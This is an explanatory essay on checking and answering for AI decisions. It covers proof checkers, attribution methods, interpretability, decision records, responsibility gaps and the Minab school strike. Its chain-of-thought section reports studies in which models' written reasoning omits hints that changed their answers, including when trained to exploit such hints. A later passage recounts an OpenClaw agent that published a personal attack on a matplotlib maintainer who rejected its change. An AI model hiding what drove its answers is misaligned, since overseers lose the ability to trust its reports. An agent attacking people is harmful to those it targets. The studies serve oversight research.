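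Mathematicians understood the unit distance disproof before it was fully formalized. Alon and colleagues published their version on the day OpenAI announced the result, more than a month before Alexeev had a complete formal version.

### The destination without the journey

The Fields Medal-winning mathematician Terence Tao has complained that AI gives mathematicians answers without the work of reaching them, Schliesser (2026) reports in *In the Next Great Transformation AI will not eliminate genuine expertise*. Through that work, mathematicians learn which tools fail and how different parts of the subject relate to each other. Tao also complained that AI systems present wrong answers as completely certain.

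A proof checker deals with the complaint about certainty, since mathematicians no longer need the system to assess its own work. It also weakens Schliesser's worry that any machines built to check AI would be opaque too, so that skilled people would always have to check the answers. People can write and study a small kernel far more easily than a neural network. But the bugs found in 2026 show that he was partly right, and skilled people still have to check the statements.

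The complaint about the journey is harder to answer. Schliesser thinks that, with time and effort, people might be able to reverse engineer the machine's route, but they may not need to. Sawin and his colleagues simplified the unit distance argument, finding a better route than the model's and understanding the result through it. People can also work from the formal proof. According to a presentation by Lean (2026), a team led by Johan Commelin used Lean as a guide to verify and simplify a difficult theorem of Peter Scholze's without fully understanding the proof. Scholze, who had "small lingering doubts" about his own argument, compared Lean to an assistant for getting through a jungle.

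Such work recovers a reason the theorem is true, but not everything Tao values. Most of the model's attempts at the unit distance problem were constructions that failed, and a tidy proof leaves those out. Thomas Bloom, one of the nine, asked whether the disproof had taught mathematicians something new and answered with "a moderated yes". The disproof showed that number theory was more useful to geometry than they had suspected, but it contained no powerful new geometric tools.

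How much this matters depends on what people want from a theorem. An engineer who uses one needs only to know that it is true. The mathematician William Thurston, however, held that mathematicians produce human understanding, and on that view a library of certified but unread proofs is unfinished work. The Association for Human Mathematics (AHM, 2026) responded similarly to OpenAI's October release. It called the release of over 700 files at once a demonstration of power and asked for a science "that centers human understanding". That objection would apply even if every file were correct. Finishing the work also requires trained people, and there may be fewer of them in the future.

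### What could carry a certificate outside mathematics

A benefits refusal, a diagnosis or a military strategy cannot be checked the way a proof can. A proof derives an exact statement from axioms that everybody has accepted. Somebody has to find out whether a particular claimant has lied, whether a shadow on a scan is a tumour, or how an enemy will respond to an attack, because no set of axioms implies the answer.

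Parts of these decisions could still be put in a form that can be checked. Park, a mathematician, proposes requiring AI systems that do consequential reasoning to "expose their decision-critical claims in a formal, machine-checkable form", because a fluent explanation can persuade people even when it is invalid. Park concedes that a valid proof may rest on false premises, serve the wrong objective or answer a badly specified question.

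The most obvious candidate is the step from facts and rules to a decision:

$$(\text{facts} \wedge \text{rules}) \Rightarrow \text{decision}$$

Suppose the system recommends refusing a claimant because her savings exceed a fixed limit. A checker could confirm that the refusal follows from the written rule and her recorded savings, but the officer would still need evidence that the record is accurate.

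An institution can also ask for proof about the program itself. A proof can cover every case, including those that no software test has tried. De Moura (2026), in *Lean*, describes an AI that converted a widely used file-compression library into Lean and proved the code correct for every possible input. A benefits office might want a guarantee that an older bank account never raises a claimant's fraud score. The proof is short for a model with a single layer of weights. The score rises and falls with a weighted sum of the inputs, so if the weight on the account's age is zero or negative, a greater age cannot raise the score. The same guarantee is much harder to obtain for a network with multiple layers.

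Similarly, a hospital could require proof that its dosing software never exceeds the maximum dose for a patient's weight, even though nobody can prove that the diagnosis is correct. Military planners could check that a plan stays within the available fuel, whatever the enemy does.

The Yang–Mills committee's trouble with its first formal theorem would come up here too, probably more often. An office could prove that its model never receives a claimant's nationality. Claimants care about whether the model treats nationalities fairly, and the proof would not establish this, because other details in the file may reveal where someone comes from. Lawyers would also have to agree on a formal version of words such as "reasonable" before a checker could use them.

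## What explanations and records can recover afterwards

Most decisions in a benefits office will never come with a certificate, so when a claimant challenges a decision, the office has to work backwards from the output. It can calculate which facts raised the score, study the model's internal numbers, read any reasons the model wrote, or rerun the case from its logs. An after-the-fact explanation of an output may not describe its real causes.

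### Scoring the inputs

Feature-attribution methods give each fact in a case a score for how much it contributed to the output. LIME, a widely used one, makes many altered copies of the claimant's request and runs them through the fraud model. It then fits a simple weighted sum to the results, giving the most importance to the copies closest to the original, and presents the sum's weights as the explanation.

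SHAP, another common method, borrows a rule from game theory for dividing a payoff among players. It adds the facts to an empty request one at a time, notes how far the score rises with each, and averages over every order in which it could have added them. If $P$ is the set of facts that come before fact $i$ in a given order, and $v$ is the score the model gives to a set of facts, then with $n$ facts

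$$\phi_i = \frac{1}{n!}\sum_{\text{orders}}\left[v(P\cup\{i\}) - v(P)\right]$$

Both methods summarize the results of many reruns of the model with altered facts. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) points out that they use only the model's inputs and outputs. They therefore can't retrace the steps in between. They don't justify the output either, since a fact can raise the score without being a sign of fraud.

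The methods also disagree with each other. *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022) measured how similarly they rank the facts in the same case, using a correlation in which 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. According to *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), the median correlation between methods widely treated as interchangeable was below 0.5. The results depended on the data. On images, LIME and a version of SHAP had a correlation of 0.90, while two methods that score individual pixels had a correlation of 0.001.

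An invented case shows how this can happen without anyone making a mistake. Suppose the fraud model gives 0.10 to a request with nothing unusual in it. The claimant shares an address and a telephone number with earlier claims because they all came from the same house. Either match raises the score by 0.60, and having both raises it no further. A new bank account adds 0.23, for a total of 0.93. SHAP splits the 0.60 equally, so the address and the telephone number get 0.30 each and the account gets 0.23. A simpler method removes one fact at a time and records how far the score falls. It gives 0.23 to the account and 0 to both the address and the telephone number, since either one is enough to keep the score up. An officer using SHAP would tell the claimant that her address and telephone number mattered most, while one using the simpler method would tell her that only the account mattered.

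*Local Additive Feature Attribution* argues that much of the reported disagreement between attribution methods arises because they compute different quantities. It also cites a proof that no attribution method can have all of a short list of intuitively desirable properties, so a better method won't remove the problem entirely. An office that chose its method after receiving a complaint could pick whichever explanation looked best, so it should decide in advance which method to use and what counts as an "empty" request. It should also tell claimants what the numbers measure.

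### Looking inside the model

Interpretability researchers study the numbers inside a model to trace how a particular input leads to a particular output. In February 2026 Bengio and colleagues reported that researchers often can't do this. General-purpose models spread information across billions or trillions of weights, and the techniques for studying them need major simplifying assumptions and can mislead people who use them incorrectly. In one proof of concept, the techniques helped evaluators find harmful behaviour in a language model. But developers did not commonly use them, nobody had shown that they could compete with other ways of evaluating a model, and experts disagreed about how promising they were.

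Interest in explainability has grown quickly. *From Interpretability to Control* (2026), which reviews six years of a workshop on trustworthy language technology, counts 11 papers on the subject in 2026, up from 2 the year before, though this measures effort rather than success. The review attributes the revival to methods that examine a model's internals, whereas the workshop's earlier papers had mostly used feature attribution.

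*Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2026) gives more direct evidence of the difficulty. The researchers had a language model analyse 200 pieces of computer code for security flaws, and trained simple classifiers, known as probes, to tell from its internal numbers whether its written analysis contained certain steps. The probes did well, with an AUC of 0.84 to 0.98. But classifiers that saw only the text did about as well, and the model was rereading that text at the time, so the probes may have detected only what was in the text.

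The researchers then held the internal pattern associated with identifying a flaw at its average value, which changed the model's verdict in 15 of 59 cases. Doing the same to random patterns changed the verdict in 5 to 11 cases. The pattern probably influences the verdict, but the statistical evidence is borderline, and the result falls far short of explaining an individual verdict on a particular piece of code. In a second study, the researchers looked for what made models change their answers when a question cited an authority. They tried seven kinds of analysis and found no compact mechanism. They note that one may still exist, or that the computation may be spread through the network.

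Of these approaches, only interpretability could fully retrace how a model produced an output, and so far it recovers only parts of that process. A benefits office that rents a model over the internet can't attempt it, because the supplier keeps the weights.

### The reasons a model writes

The chain of thought that a language model writes before answering is much easier to read, but an office may not get to see it. Li and colleagues distinguish the raw text from a summary that the supplier releases instead, and both from an explanation written for the user. A summary can leave out the hesitation and self-correction that a reviewer would need to see to judge how firm the conclusion was.

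Even the raw text of a model's reasoning may omit what changed its answer. Anthropic researchers tested this in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), which Young's *Lie to Me* (2026) describes and extends. They inserted hints into multiple-choice questions and examined the cases in which a hint had changed the model's answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning acknowledged the hint only 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1's 39%. Reasoning that left out the hint tended to be longer than reasoning that mentioned it. When the researchers' training made models exploit such hints more, the reasoning still mentioned them in under 2% of cases.

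Those models are now old. Young tested 12 models with public weights on 498 questions each, first without a hint and then with hints pointing to a wrong answer. The models switched to the hinted answer in 10,276 cases, and their reasoning acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of them. That rate ranged from 39.7% to 89.9% across models and was only weakly related to model size.

This doesn't establish that models have become more candid. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8% in Young's test, almost double its earlier result. Young suggests that the new hints were more explicit, that the supplier may have updated the model, and that the new judge had a broader idea of what counts as acknowledgement. The choice of judge matters a great deal. Young (2026), in *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure*, applied three tests to the same 10,276 pieces of reasoning and got overall rates of 69.7%, 74.4% and 82.6%.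 Two of the tests compare as follows:

| Hint | Acknowledged, by keyword search and then a panel of AI judges | Acknowledged, by a single AI judge |
|---|---|---|
| A professor's opinion | 97.3% | 53.9% |
| The model's own supposed earlier answer | 68.6% | 35.5% |
| An answer key in the question's data tags | 60.4% | 69.9% |
| The answer an automatic grader expects | 80.6% | 77.7% |
| An answer key obtained without authorisation | 88.4% | 79.4% |

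The gap for the professor's opinion arises mostly because the keyword search accepts any mention of the professor, while the single judge had to decide whether the reasoning depended on the professor's view. A model might mention the professor politely and then give an unrelated argument for the same answer. Whether an explanation matches the process that produced the answer, which researchers call faithfulness, is hard to measure because nobody can observe that process directly. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) notes that researchers use various substitute measures, which can lead to different conclusions, and describes validating faithfulness as an open problem.

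Users who see only the final answer are less likely to learn about the hint. Using a rough keyword count, Young found mentions of the hint in the reasoning about 87.5% of the time and in the final answer only 28.6% of the time. For GPT-OSS-120B, an OpenAI model, the figures were 93% and 0%.

A reviewer can't assume that a model which reports one kind of influence will report another. Cornish and Rogers, in *Examining the Faithfulness of Deepseek R1's Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, tested DeepSeek-R1 on 445 logical puzzles. The model acknowledged a strong harmful hint in 94.6% of cases but helpful hints in fewer than 2%. The low rate for helpful hints is harder to interpret, because the model might have solved some of those puzzles without help.

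### Whether the written steps do any work

Other researchers alter the reasoning itself and check whether the answer changes. In *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity*, Basu and Chakraborty (2026) deleted one sentence at a time from the reasoning of 16 models. This changed the answer of OpenAI's o4-mini 74% to 88% of the time on five of six tasks, but changed the answer of Claude Opus 4.6 less than 2% of the time on 486 medical questions. In one example, the model listed a high count of one type of white blood cell among its reasons for a diagnosis, but would almost certainly have given the same diagnosis without that step.

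Basu and Chakraborty seem too quick to call such reasoning "decorative". Removing one step at a time can mislead, just as removing one fact at a time misled the officer about the shared address. A diagnosis supported by several good reasons should stay the same when one is removed, and the model could still read the patient's details in the question. Still, the low figure shows that a reviewer can't treat each listed step as necessary to the answer.

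Saffarini's *Decorative Chain-of-Thought* used a more demanding test, planting an error in one step of the model's written reasoning, for example a changed sum or a swapped fact. In about a fifth of trials across eleven leading models, the answer stayed the same, even though the model could repeat the faulty reasoning when asked. The model might have silently corrected the error, but then the written reasoning still wouldn't show how it reached the answer.

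Asking for more explanation doesn't seem to help. Basu and Chakraborty told one model to explain why each of its steps was necessary. It wrote 17.6 steps on average instead of 12.3, but deleting a step changed the answer about as rarely as before. According to *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026), asking a model for an explanation can even make its answers worse.

Some explanations are easier to test because they make a prediction. For example, a model might generate the explanation that it would have recommended approval if the claimant's address had not matched earlier claims. The office can test this by removing the match and running the request again. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) tested such explanations and found that larger models were better at naming changes that altered their answers. Their success rate rose by 12 percentage points with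 each doubling in size. This doesn't contradict Young's finding about size, because a model can identify a change that would flip its answer and still omit what influenced that answer.

An office can also test for a suspected influence. *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) describes a method that changes a single factor, such as adding the word "secretly" to a story about someone who stays late to finish a colleague's report. If the model's moral verdict changes, its explanation should mention the secrecy. An office could similarly change only the claimant's postcode. If the recommendation changes but the written reasons don't mention the postcode, they have left out a factor that affected the result.

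### People misreport their reasons too

Defenders of these systems can reply that people are no better at explaining their own decisions. Subjects in Johansson's experiment sincerely explained why they had chosen a photograph they had rejected. An officer who refuses a claimant because of her accent may honestly believe her payslips were the reason.

The reply works against anyone who would ban a model for giving imperfect accounts of itself but accept similar accounts from staff. However, it doesn't make the model's accounts more accurate. If neither officers' nor models' accounts of their own motives are reliable, a tribunal should give both less weight and rely more on the payslips.

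An office can measure how often a model's reasoning omits a planted influence, as Young did, but few offices could run thousands of such trials on their staff. But officers differ in what sways them, so one may notice what another missed, whereas an office that sends every claim through one model has the same blind spot in all its decisions.

### What a replay needs

Most of these tests require running the case again, so the office has to keep the exact input, any documents the system looked up, the instructions that accompanied the request, and the model version and settings. It also needs the thresholds and other rules that turned the model's output into a recommendation, and a record of what staff changed afterwards. Without that record, a reviewer reading the refusal letter could mistake an officer's sentence for the model's.

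In *Who is responsible when the AI is wrong?*, an article for an association of privacy professionals, Piernot writes that companies often log what they send to an AI service and what it returns, but not the model version, the instructions it received, the documents it looked up or the thresholds that shaped the result. The system may then behave differently months after it was tested, and nobody can establish which configuration produced the disputed result.

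Even with complete records, a language model may give a different answer the second time. It usually picks each next word at random, according to probabilities that it calculates from a number $z_i$ for each candidate word:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

The temperature $T$ controls how random the choice of word is. As $T$ approaches 0, the model almost always picks the word with the highest number. But computers round their results, so adding the same numbers in a different order can change the last digits. A supplier's machines may change that order from one run to the next. If two words are nearly tied, the model may then pick a different one, and the rest of the text may differ too. A supplier may also change a model without changing its name. Young used a temperature of 0 but still couldn't rule out that DeepSeek-R1 had been updated.

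The office can measure this variation by rerunning the request many times. If 55 of 100 reruns produce a recommendation to refuse, the original recommendation was close to a coin toss, which a single matching rerun would have hidden. If all 100 produce the same recommendation, the result is stable, though it could still be wrong.

### Evidence held by several suppliers

Often no single organisation has everything needed to replay a decision. Suppose the benefits office buys its software from one company, which sends requests to a second company's language model, which runs on a third company's computers. The software also checks addresses against a fourth company's database. The office has the claimant's form and the recommendation. The software company has the prompt, the model company knows which version was running, and the database company may have corrected the address since. Piernot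 concludes that the organisation that must explain a decision often doesn't hold the evidence it needs.

*Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* (Hopkins, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) describes such arrangements as AI supply chains and notes that companies often disclose little about whom they depend on. These chains are also harder to trace than those for physical goods. Investigators can usually trace a faulty brake to its manufacturer, but one AI system's output may become another's input or training data, and different sources can produce the same output. Investigators who find a fault in the last system may therefore be unable to determine where it began.

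The practical remedy is for an office's contracts to require every supplier to keep its part of the record and hand it over on request. A government department may have enough buying power to insist on this, but a small charity that subscribes to the same model probably doesn't, and can save only what appears on its own screen.

### Flight recorders and decision records

Schliesser wondered whether anyone could build an equivalent of an aircraft's flight recorder for language models at a reasonable cost. A flight recorder stores a fixed list of measurements during the flight, the crew can't edit them afterwards, and accident investigators who don't work for the airline can read them. Institutions could apply these parts of the idea to AI decisions without any advance in interpretability.

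Air accident investigators can use a log of speed, altitude and control positions because engineers understand how those things affect an aircraft. An office could in principle store every number that a language model computed on the way to an answer, but nobody has a comparable understanding of how those numbers produce the answer. A recorder for AI would therefore make it much easier to reproduce an output, but not much easier to work out how the model reached it. A model's chain of thought is more like a cockpit voice recording, which investigators compare with the instrument data because the crew may never mention what really caused the accident.

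One proposal tries to make the record itself more informative. Seck (2026), in *Governed Reasoning for Institutional AI*, argues that an explanation should be a record of the reasoning as it occurred rather than a summary that someone assembles later. Seck's system divides a decision into nine kinds of operation, such as retrieving evidence, classifying it and checking it against rules. Each operation has to fill in set fields, and the system stores the results in a chain. In a typical chain of this kind, each entry $r_k$ gets a code computed from its own contents and from the code before it:

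$$h_k = H(h_{k-1}, r_k)$$

The function $H$ gives a completely different result if even one character changes, so if someone later edited an entry, every code after it would no longer match. An office that controlled the whole chain could still hide the edit by recomputing the codes, unless it had already given someone else a copy of the latest code.

Such a chain can prove that nobody has altered the record, but not that the record was accurate. A language model fills in the fields, and its stated reason for classifying an address as suspicious may be no more faithful than any other chain of thought. Dividing the work helps if each operation receives only what earlier ones recorded. An investigator would then know what information the final step had, and could correct one finding and rerun the rest. This would show how the decision moved from one step to the next, but not how the model reached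 its result within each step.

Seck tested the system on 11 appeals against health insurers' refusals to approve treatment. It decided 10 correctly, compared with 6 and 5 for two ordinary designs, and sent its mistakes to a person for review. Eleven cases are too few to establish much, and the test did not check whether the recorded reasons were the real ones. In *Understanding-First AI Engineering*, Zhu, Lu and Ding (2026) also propose shared records that would give different audiences different views of the same evidence, but they have tried the idea only on two invented cases.

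### What a persuasive explanation supports

Zhu and colleagues warn that a false explanation can still satisfy its reader. For one of the security analyses that Li and colleagues collected, a model generated the claim that a hidden zero character in a piece of text would make a program reserve too little memory, because the function that measures the text stops at the first zero. This sounds plausible, and a panel of three AI judges unanimously accepted it, although they had the code and the reference answer. Two human reviewers rejected it. The claim is wrong because the functions that copy the text stop at the same zero, so the copy fits in the reserved memory. Over the whole test, the panel identified only 4 of 34 incorrect analyses.

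A reviewer also learns little from what an explanation leaves out. Suppose an officer thinks there is a 20% chance that the claimant's postcode changed the model's recommendation, and the written reasons don't mention it. If the reasons mention a real influence with probability $r$, and never mention the postcode when it made no difference, the chance becomes

$$\frac{0.2(1-r)}{0.2(1-r) + 0.8}$$

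With Young's average of 69.7% for the raw reasoning, this comes to 7%. With 28.6% for final answers, it is 15%, so the officer has hardly learned anything. These rates come from hints in exam questions and could be quite different for postcodes. An officer worried about the postcode would do better to have someone change it and run the request again.

The officer can still use the explanation as a list of things to check. If one of those checks uncovers a forged payslip, the refusal letter should give the forgery as the office's reason, without claiming that it explains the system's output.

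## Who answers for a decision when nobody can retrace it

Suppose the claimant with the score of 0.93 was honest. The office refused her advance, she borrowed money to pay the rent, and she won her appeal two months later. The office kept complete records, but its engineers still can't say why the system scored her so highly. She may want someone to explain the refusal, admit they did wrong, or repay what the loan cost her. An institution can often meet one of these demands but not the others.

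### Answerability, blame and liability

In 2007 the political scientist Mark Bovens defined accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum. The actor has to explain and justify their conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. *No One to Blame* (Nguyen, Späthe and colleagues, 2026) starts from this definition to study why accountability for AI fails. A forum can be a tribunal, a parliamentary committee or a manager, provided it is entitled to ask questions. A department that only publishes statements about its fraud model explains itself, but not to anyone who can press it for a better answer.

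Answerability is the duty to explain and defend a decision to such a forum. Blame is the judgement that someone did wrong and could have done better. Liability is the duty to pay or be punished. Punishment normally requires blame, but compensation often does not.

Compensation is affected least when nobody can retrace a decision. Whoever decides whether to compensate the claimant needs to know that she was honest and what the refusal cost her. Her payslips and loan agreement can establish both, so the institution can compensate her even if it cannot explain the refusal.

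Blame depends on what people knew and what they could have done about it. Investigators can usually find this out from emails, test reports and training records without following the system's calculations. They can check, for example, whether the officer opened the file, or whether the manager had seen figures showing that the model did badly on people who had just moved house. Opacity matters here mainly because it gives people an excuse, which may be valid, for not having known.

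Answerability weakens most, because the claimant asks for the reasons for a decision and the office has only a score. The officer can still explain why they relied on the score, and the managers can explain why they bought the system and how they tested it.

### Matthias's argument

The philosopher Andreas Matthias argued in 2004 that learned systems would break the usual connection between operating a machine and being responsible for what it does. The argument runs as follows:

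1. People deserve blame for what a machine does only if they could foresee and control it.
2. A learned system can behave in ways that neither its makers nor its users could foresee or control.
3. So nobody deserves blame for some of the harm that learned systems do.

Matthias thought society could either give up such machines, which he considered unrealistic, or accept a responsibility gap that traditional ideas of responsibility could not fill.

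The argument depends on how precisely someone has to foresee a harm. A drunk driver can't foresee whom they will hit, but deserves blame for hitting someone. The benefits office is in a similar position. If its scores are accurate and it refuses 1,000 people who score 0.93, it can expect to wrongly refuse about 70 of them, though it can't tell which ones. The second premise is true of individual errors, but much less often true of the kind of error or its frequency.

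That leaves a smaller gap, for kinds of harm that nobody could reasonably have anticipated. If careful tests had found no problem with how the model judged people who move house, and it began to misjudge them after a change in the rental market, it might be hard to find anyone to blame for the first few refusals. It would be easier to assign blame for the hundredth, because by then somebody should have been looking at the appeals.

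Filippo Santoni de Sio and Giulio Mecacci argued in 2021 that AI creates four responsibility gaps, and that philosophers had concentrated on one, the *culpability gap*, in which nobody deserves blame. In a *moral accountability gap*, people can no longer explain their own conduct to each other, as when the officer can't tell a colleague why they refused one claimant and paid the next. In a *public accountability gap*, citizens can't get an explanation from a public body. An *active responsibility gap* arises earlier, when the people who design or use a system don't recognise their duties to those it will affect, or lack the ability or motivation to fulfil them.

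Distinguishing the gaps helps because closing one may leave another open. Sacking a manager might satisfy people who want somebody to blame, but it would not tell the claimant why she looked like a fraudster. The 27 interviews with AI professionals that Nguyen and colleagues analysed offer some evidence for the active responsibility gap. They showed that people who build or run AI systems can be unaware of the professional standards meant to guide them. None of the 15 academic papers in the same study mentioned this.

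Santoni de Sio and Mecacci's remedy was "meaningful human control". *Human-controllable AI* (Liu and Xu, 2025) describes this as combining human understanding, the power to intervene, and the ability to trace responsibility to a person. The campaign group Article 36 introduced the term in a 2013 report on British weapons, and it still has no agreed definition. The ideal is easy to support, but an institution has to decide how much its staff must understand and how quickly they must be able to stop the system.

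### Whether someone can still be responsible

Somebody decided to use the system, even if nobody could foresee what it would do. Wood and Rebera (2026) note in *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems* that using an opaque system may be negligent if users can foresee that its unpredictability is likely to lead to danger. In the benefits office, the managers deserve blame for the honest people the model hurt if they bought it without testing it on their own claimants, or let officers refuse people on the score alone. The officer who signed may deserve some blame too, but a junior employee who had to follow the score or lose their job deserves far less.

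But suppose the managers did everything well. They tested the model, compared it with simpler ones, found that it wronged fewer people than staff had, and set up a fast appeal. The claimant still suffered, and it is hard to say that anybody acted badly. This may not be a gap in responsibility. When a patient has a rare reaction to a well-tested drug, people do not usually insist that someone is to blame. The lack of a culprit is a problem only if somebody should have acted differently, although the claimant is still owed an explanation and probably some money.

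People can also take on responsibility through a role. A minister may resign over a mistake by officials they never met, and a ship's captain answers for the crew. The philosopher Maximilian Kiener argues that people can volunteer to answer for harm done by AI, even if they were not at fault. This works well for answerability, because a named manager could agree in advance to meet claimants harmed by the model, investigate as far as possible, and remedy the harm. Britain's Department for Work and Pensions already names the head of a service as responsible for its fraud model.

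However, a role can't make someone guilty. Even if the manager volunteers to take the blame for an error nobody could have prevented, punishment would be unjust. A role also needs powers, because someone who can't inspect the test results, change the threshold or switch the model off can do little to protect future claimants, even if they can apologise to the current one.

The law has long made people pay for harm they did not foresee. Under strict liability, a person who keeps a dangerous animal or sells a defective product may have to compensate those it injures, even if they took every care. Nguyen and colleagues quote a professor who compares AI to a dog, since someone who is bitten sues the owner, not the dog. The European Union's new product liability rules, which apply to products put on the market after 9 December 2026, treat software as a product. Under these rules, a court can presume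 that a product was defective if technical complexity makes the defect excessively difficult to prove, so a company gains less from selling something that nobody can understand.

These rules cover injury, damaged property and lost data, so they would not help a woman who lost only money. Employers' liability might not help her either. An employer normally pays for a wrong that an employee committed at work, whether or not the employer could have foreseen it. But if the officer followed reasonable instructions and the managers tested the model properly, it may be that no employee committed a wrong, and no court treats the model as an employee. Lawmakers could require public bodies to compensate anyone whom an automated score wrongly deprives of money. That would make the office liable and give it a reason to reduce its errors.

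### Blame in the wrong place

A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash and protects the people inside. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish introduced the term *moral crumple zone* for a person who takes the blame when an automated system fails, despite having had little control over it. Blaming that person protects the technology and the reputation of those who built it.

One of Elish's examples is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. A valve stuck open and cooling water escaped. The operators believed the valve had closed because a light on the control panel had gone out, but that meant only that the system had sent the signal to close it. They cut back the emergency cooling, and part of the reactor core melted. They had acted on a misleading indicator, but it was easy to call the accident operator error.

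The benefits officer, whose name is on the letter, could easily become a crumple zone. Suppose the office expects 20 decisions an hour and gives officers no way to question a score. Officers then lack the time and information to exercise the responsibility they have been given. If a tribunal overturns a batch of refusals, managers can still cite a policy under which "the officer makes the final decision" and discipline the officer for failing to think independently.

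The person at the end of the process is not always a scapegoat. An officer who had an hour for each case and full authority to pay, but never opened the file, deserves blame. The useful test is how much control the officer actually had, which depends on working conditions that a tribunal can investigate.

The opposite failure is to blame the machine. In 2022 a chatbot on Air Canada's website wrongly told a customer, Jake Moffatt, that he could claim a bereavement discount after his flight. When he sought a refund, the airline argued that it was not liable for what the chatbot had told him. A tribunal in British Columbia took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called the argument remarkable. In 2024 the tribunal ordered the airline to pay, without needing to know how the chatbot had arrived at its answer.

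Officials can do the same thing more quietly by telling a claimant that "the system" refused her. Nguyen and colleagues discuss what the writer Dan Davies calls an accountability sink, an arrangement that absorbs blame so nobody has to answer. They also describe disclaimers and terms of service that shift blame to other companies or users. Both failures can occur over the same decision, with the managers blaming the officer, the officer blaming the score, and the supplier blaming the office's data.

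### Constitutive unaccountability

Nguyen and colleagues argue that in some arrangements of people, systems and institutions, no available actor can explain a decision, submit to judgement and face consequences. They call this *constitutive* unaccountability, because the arrangement itself leaves nobody to hold to account, however hard people try within it. Most writers on the subject treat such failures as obstacles that better audits or clearer laws could remove, which Nguyen and colleagues consider too optimistic.

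The framework is based on the 15 papers and 27 interviews, and divides the conditions into nine categories. The examples in the table apply these categories to the benefits office.

| Source of the problem | Category | Example in the benefits office |
|---|---|---|
| Structural | Actor network dynamics | The office and several suppliers each did part of the work |
| Structural | Sanction incapacity | Nobody can fine or imprison a fraud model |
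| Structural | Regulatory gap | The law is unclear, or staff do not know which standards apply |
| Technological | Systemic ambiguity | Nobody can explain a score or trace it to a particular choice |
| Technological | Temporal rationalisation | Scores arrive faster than staff can check them, and the developers have left |
| Technological | Moral incapacity | The model cannot understand blame or learn from punishment |
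| Normative | Accountability displacement | Managers blame the officer, who blames the model |
| Normative | Ideological rationalisation | Managers present AI as inevitable or too complex to govern |
| Normative | Economic-driven prioritisation | The office puts speed and savings first |

The categories divide into 20 narrower conditions, each with a diagnostic question. The framework also includes eight links through which one category makes another worse. For example, a supplier protecting its trade secrets makes the system harder to understand and therefore harder to oversee. This improves on treating each obstacle separately, because an office with a perfect explanation of its model could still have managers who prefer not to answer for it.

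Nguyen and colleagues applied the questions to OpenClaw, open-source software for running AI agents. An OpenClaw agent had proposed a change to matplotlib, a widely used programming library, and a maintainer had rejected it. The agent then wrote and published a personal attack on the maintainer. It used an identity that seemed human, and for over a week nobody could identify the person running it. The maintainer estimated that about a quarter of the comments he saw took the agent's side. The researchers detected 17 of their 20 conditions.

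The case also shows a weakness in the framework. The agent had an operator all along, but there was no way to find that person. A rule requiring every agent to carry its operator's registered name would have changed the situation considerably. Nguyen and colleagues allow for this, since they say only that accountability is impossible while the arrangement lasts, and that some arrangements must change more deeply than others. But then many of their conditions look much like the removable obstacles they wanted to get away from, because an institution or a government can make the law clearer or allow more time for each case.

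Two of the categories, sanction incapacity and moral incapacity, are permanent for today's systems, but they matter only if someone tries to hold the system itself to account, which no one should do. An office can work through the 20 questions before it buys a model, and if it can't name a person with the knowledge and authority to answer for the decisions, it should change the arrangement or not use the model.

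### The strike on the school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US-Israeli war on Iran, missiles hit a girls' primary school in the southern Iranian town of Minab. Global Issues' *UN fact-finding mission on Iran focuses on plight of civilians* (2026) reports that independent experts appointed by the UN concluded that American Tomahawk missiles killed more than 150 people there, about 120 of them children. Other death tolls go as high as the Iranian authorities' figure of at least 175.

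US forces used AI heavily in the opening attack. The Maven Smart System, made by the American software company Palantir, combines satellite images, drone footage and intelligence reports to identify potential targets. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) says Maven helped US forces strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours. *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (2026), a critical commentary, says Maven was behind almost all of the 13,500 US strikes in Iran. Maven therefore probably played some part at Minab, but these figures don't show whether it contributed to the mistake.

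Torpey (2026), in *Pentagon Investigators Say Overreliance on Palantir AI Tech Contributed to U.S. Strike*, summarises the more specific account, which unnamed officials involved in an internal Pentagon review gave to Bloomberg. They said American databases had listed the compound for years as a facility of Iran's Revolutionary Guards. Staff entered it into Maven with other candidates, and it came out as a recommended target for the first day. Some users expected Maven to flag out-of-date records or contradictions in the intelligence, though it is unclear why.

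The information that could have saved the school was in sources people could check, not hidden in a neural network. Satellite images indicate that walls and separate entrances had cut the school off from the neighbouring base by 2017, and a 2018 image shows a football pitch and playground markings. The school had a website and appeared on Google Maps. One analyst reportedly noticed changes as early as 2019, but recorded them in a system not connected to the main targeting database.

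Palantir told Bloomberg that it "is not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies" and that there was no evidence its software was at fault. Two people familiar with its contracts agreed that the government was primarily responsible for the data. After the strike, a person familiar with the work said, the company added features that re-examine the intelligence behind a target and flag inconsistencies. TIME's *Palantir's New Pitch* (2026) describes the company's new emphasis on civilian protection. The added features show that such checks were possible, but not that Palantir had promised them earlier.

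Maven reportedly also ran Anthropic's Claude at the time. The Next Web reported in June 2026 that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said he did not know what role, if any, Claude had played in the strike, and that a human makes the final decision. Both statements may be true, but they show how little a supplier may know about a decision its model might have contributed to. They also do not establish what the human had time to check.

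The Pentagon opened an investigation in March and interviewed service members, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*, which relays CNN's reporting. More than 120 House Democrats wrote to the defence secretary that month to ask about Maven's role. Members of Congress demanded the results again in July (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*). The findings were still unpublished on 26 November, O'Connor notes, although officials had told Bloomberg by September that the report had been nearly complete for months.

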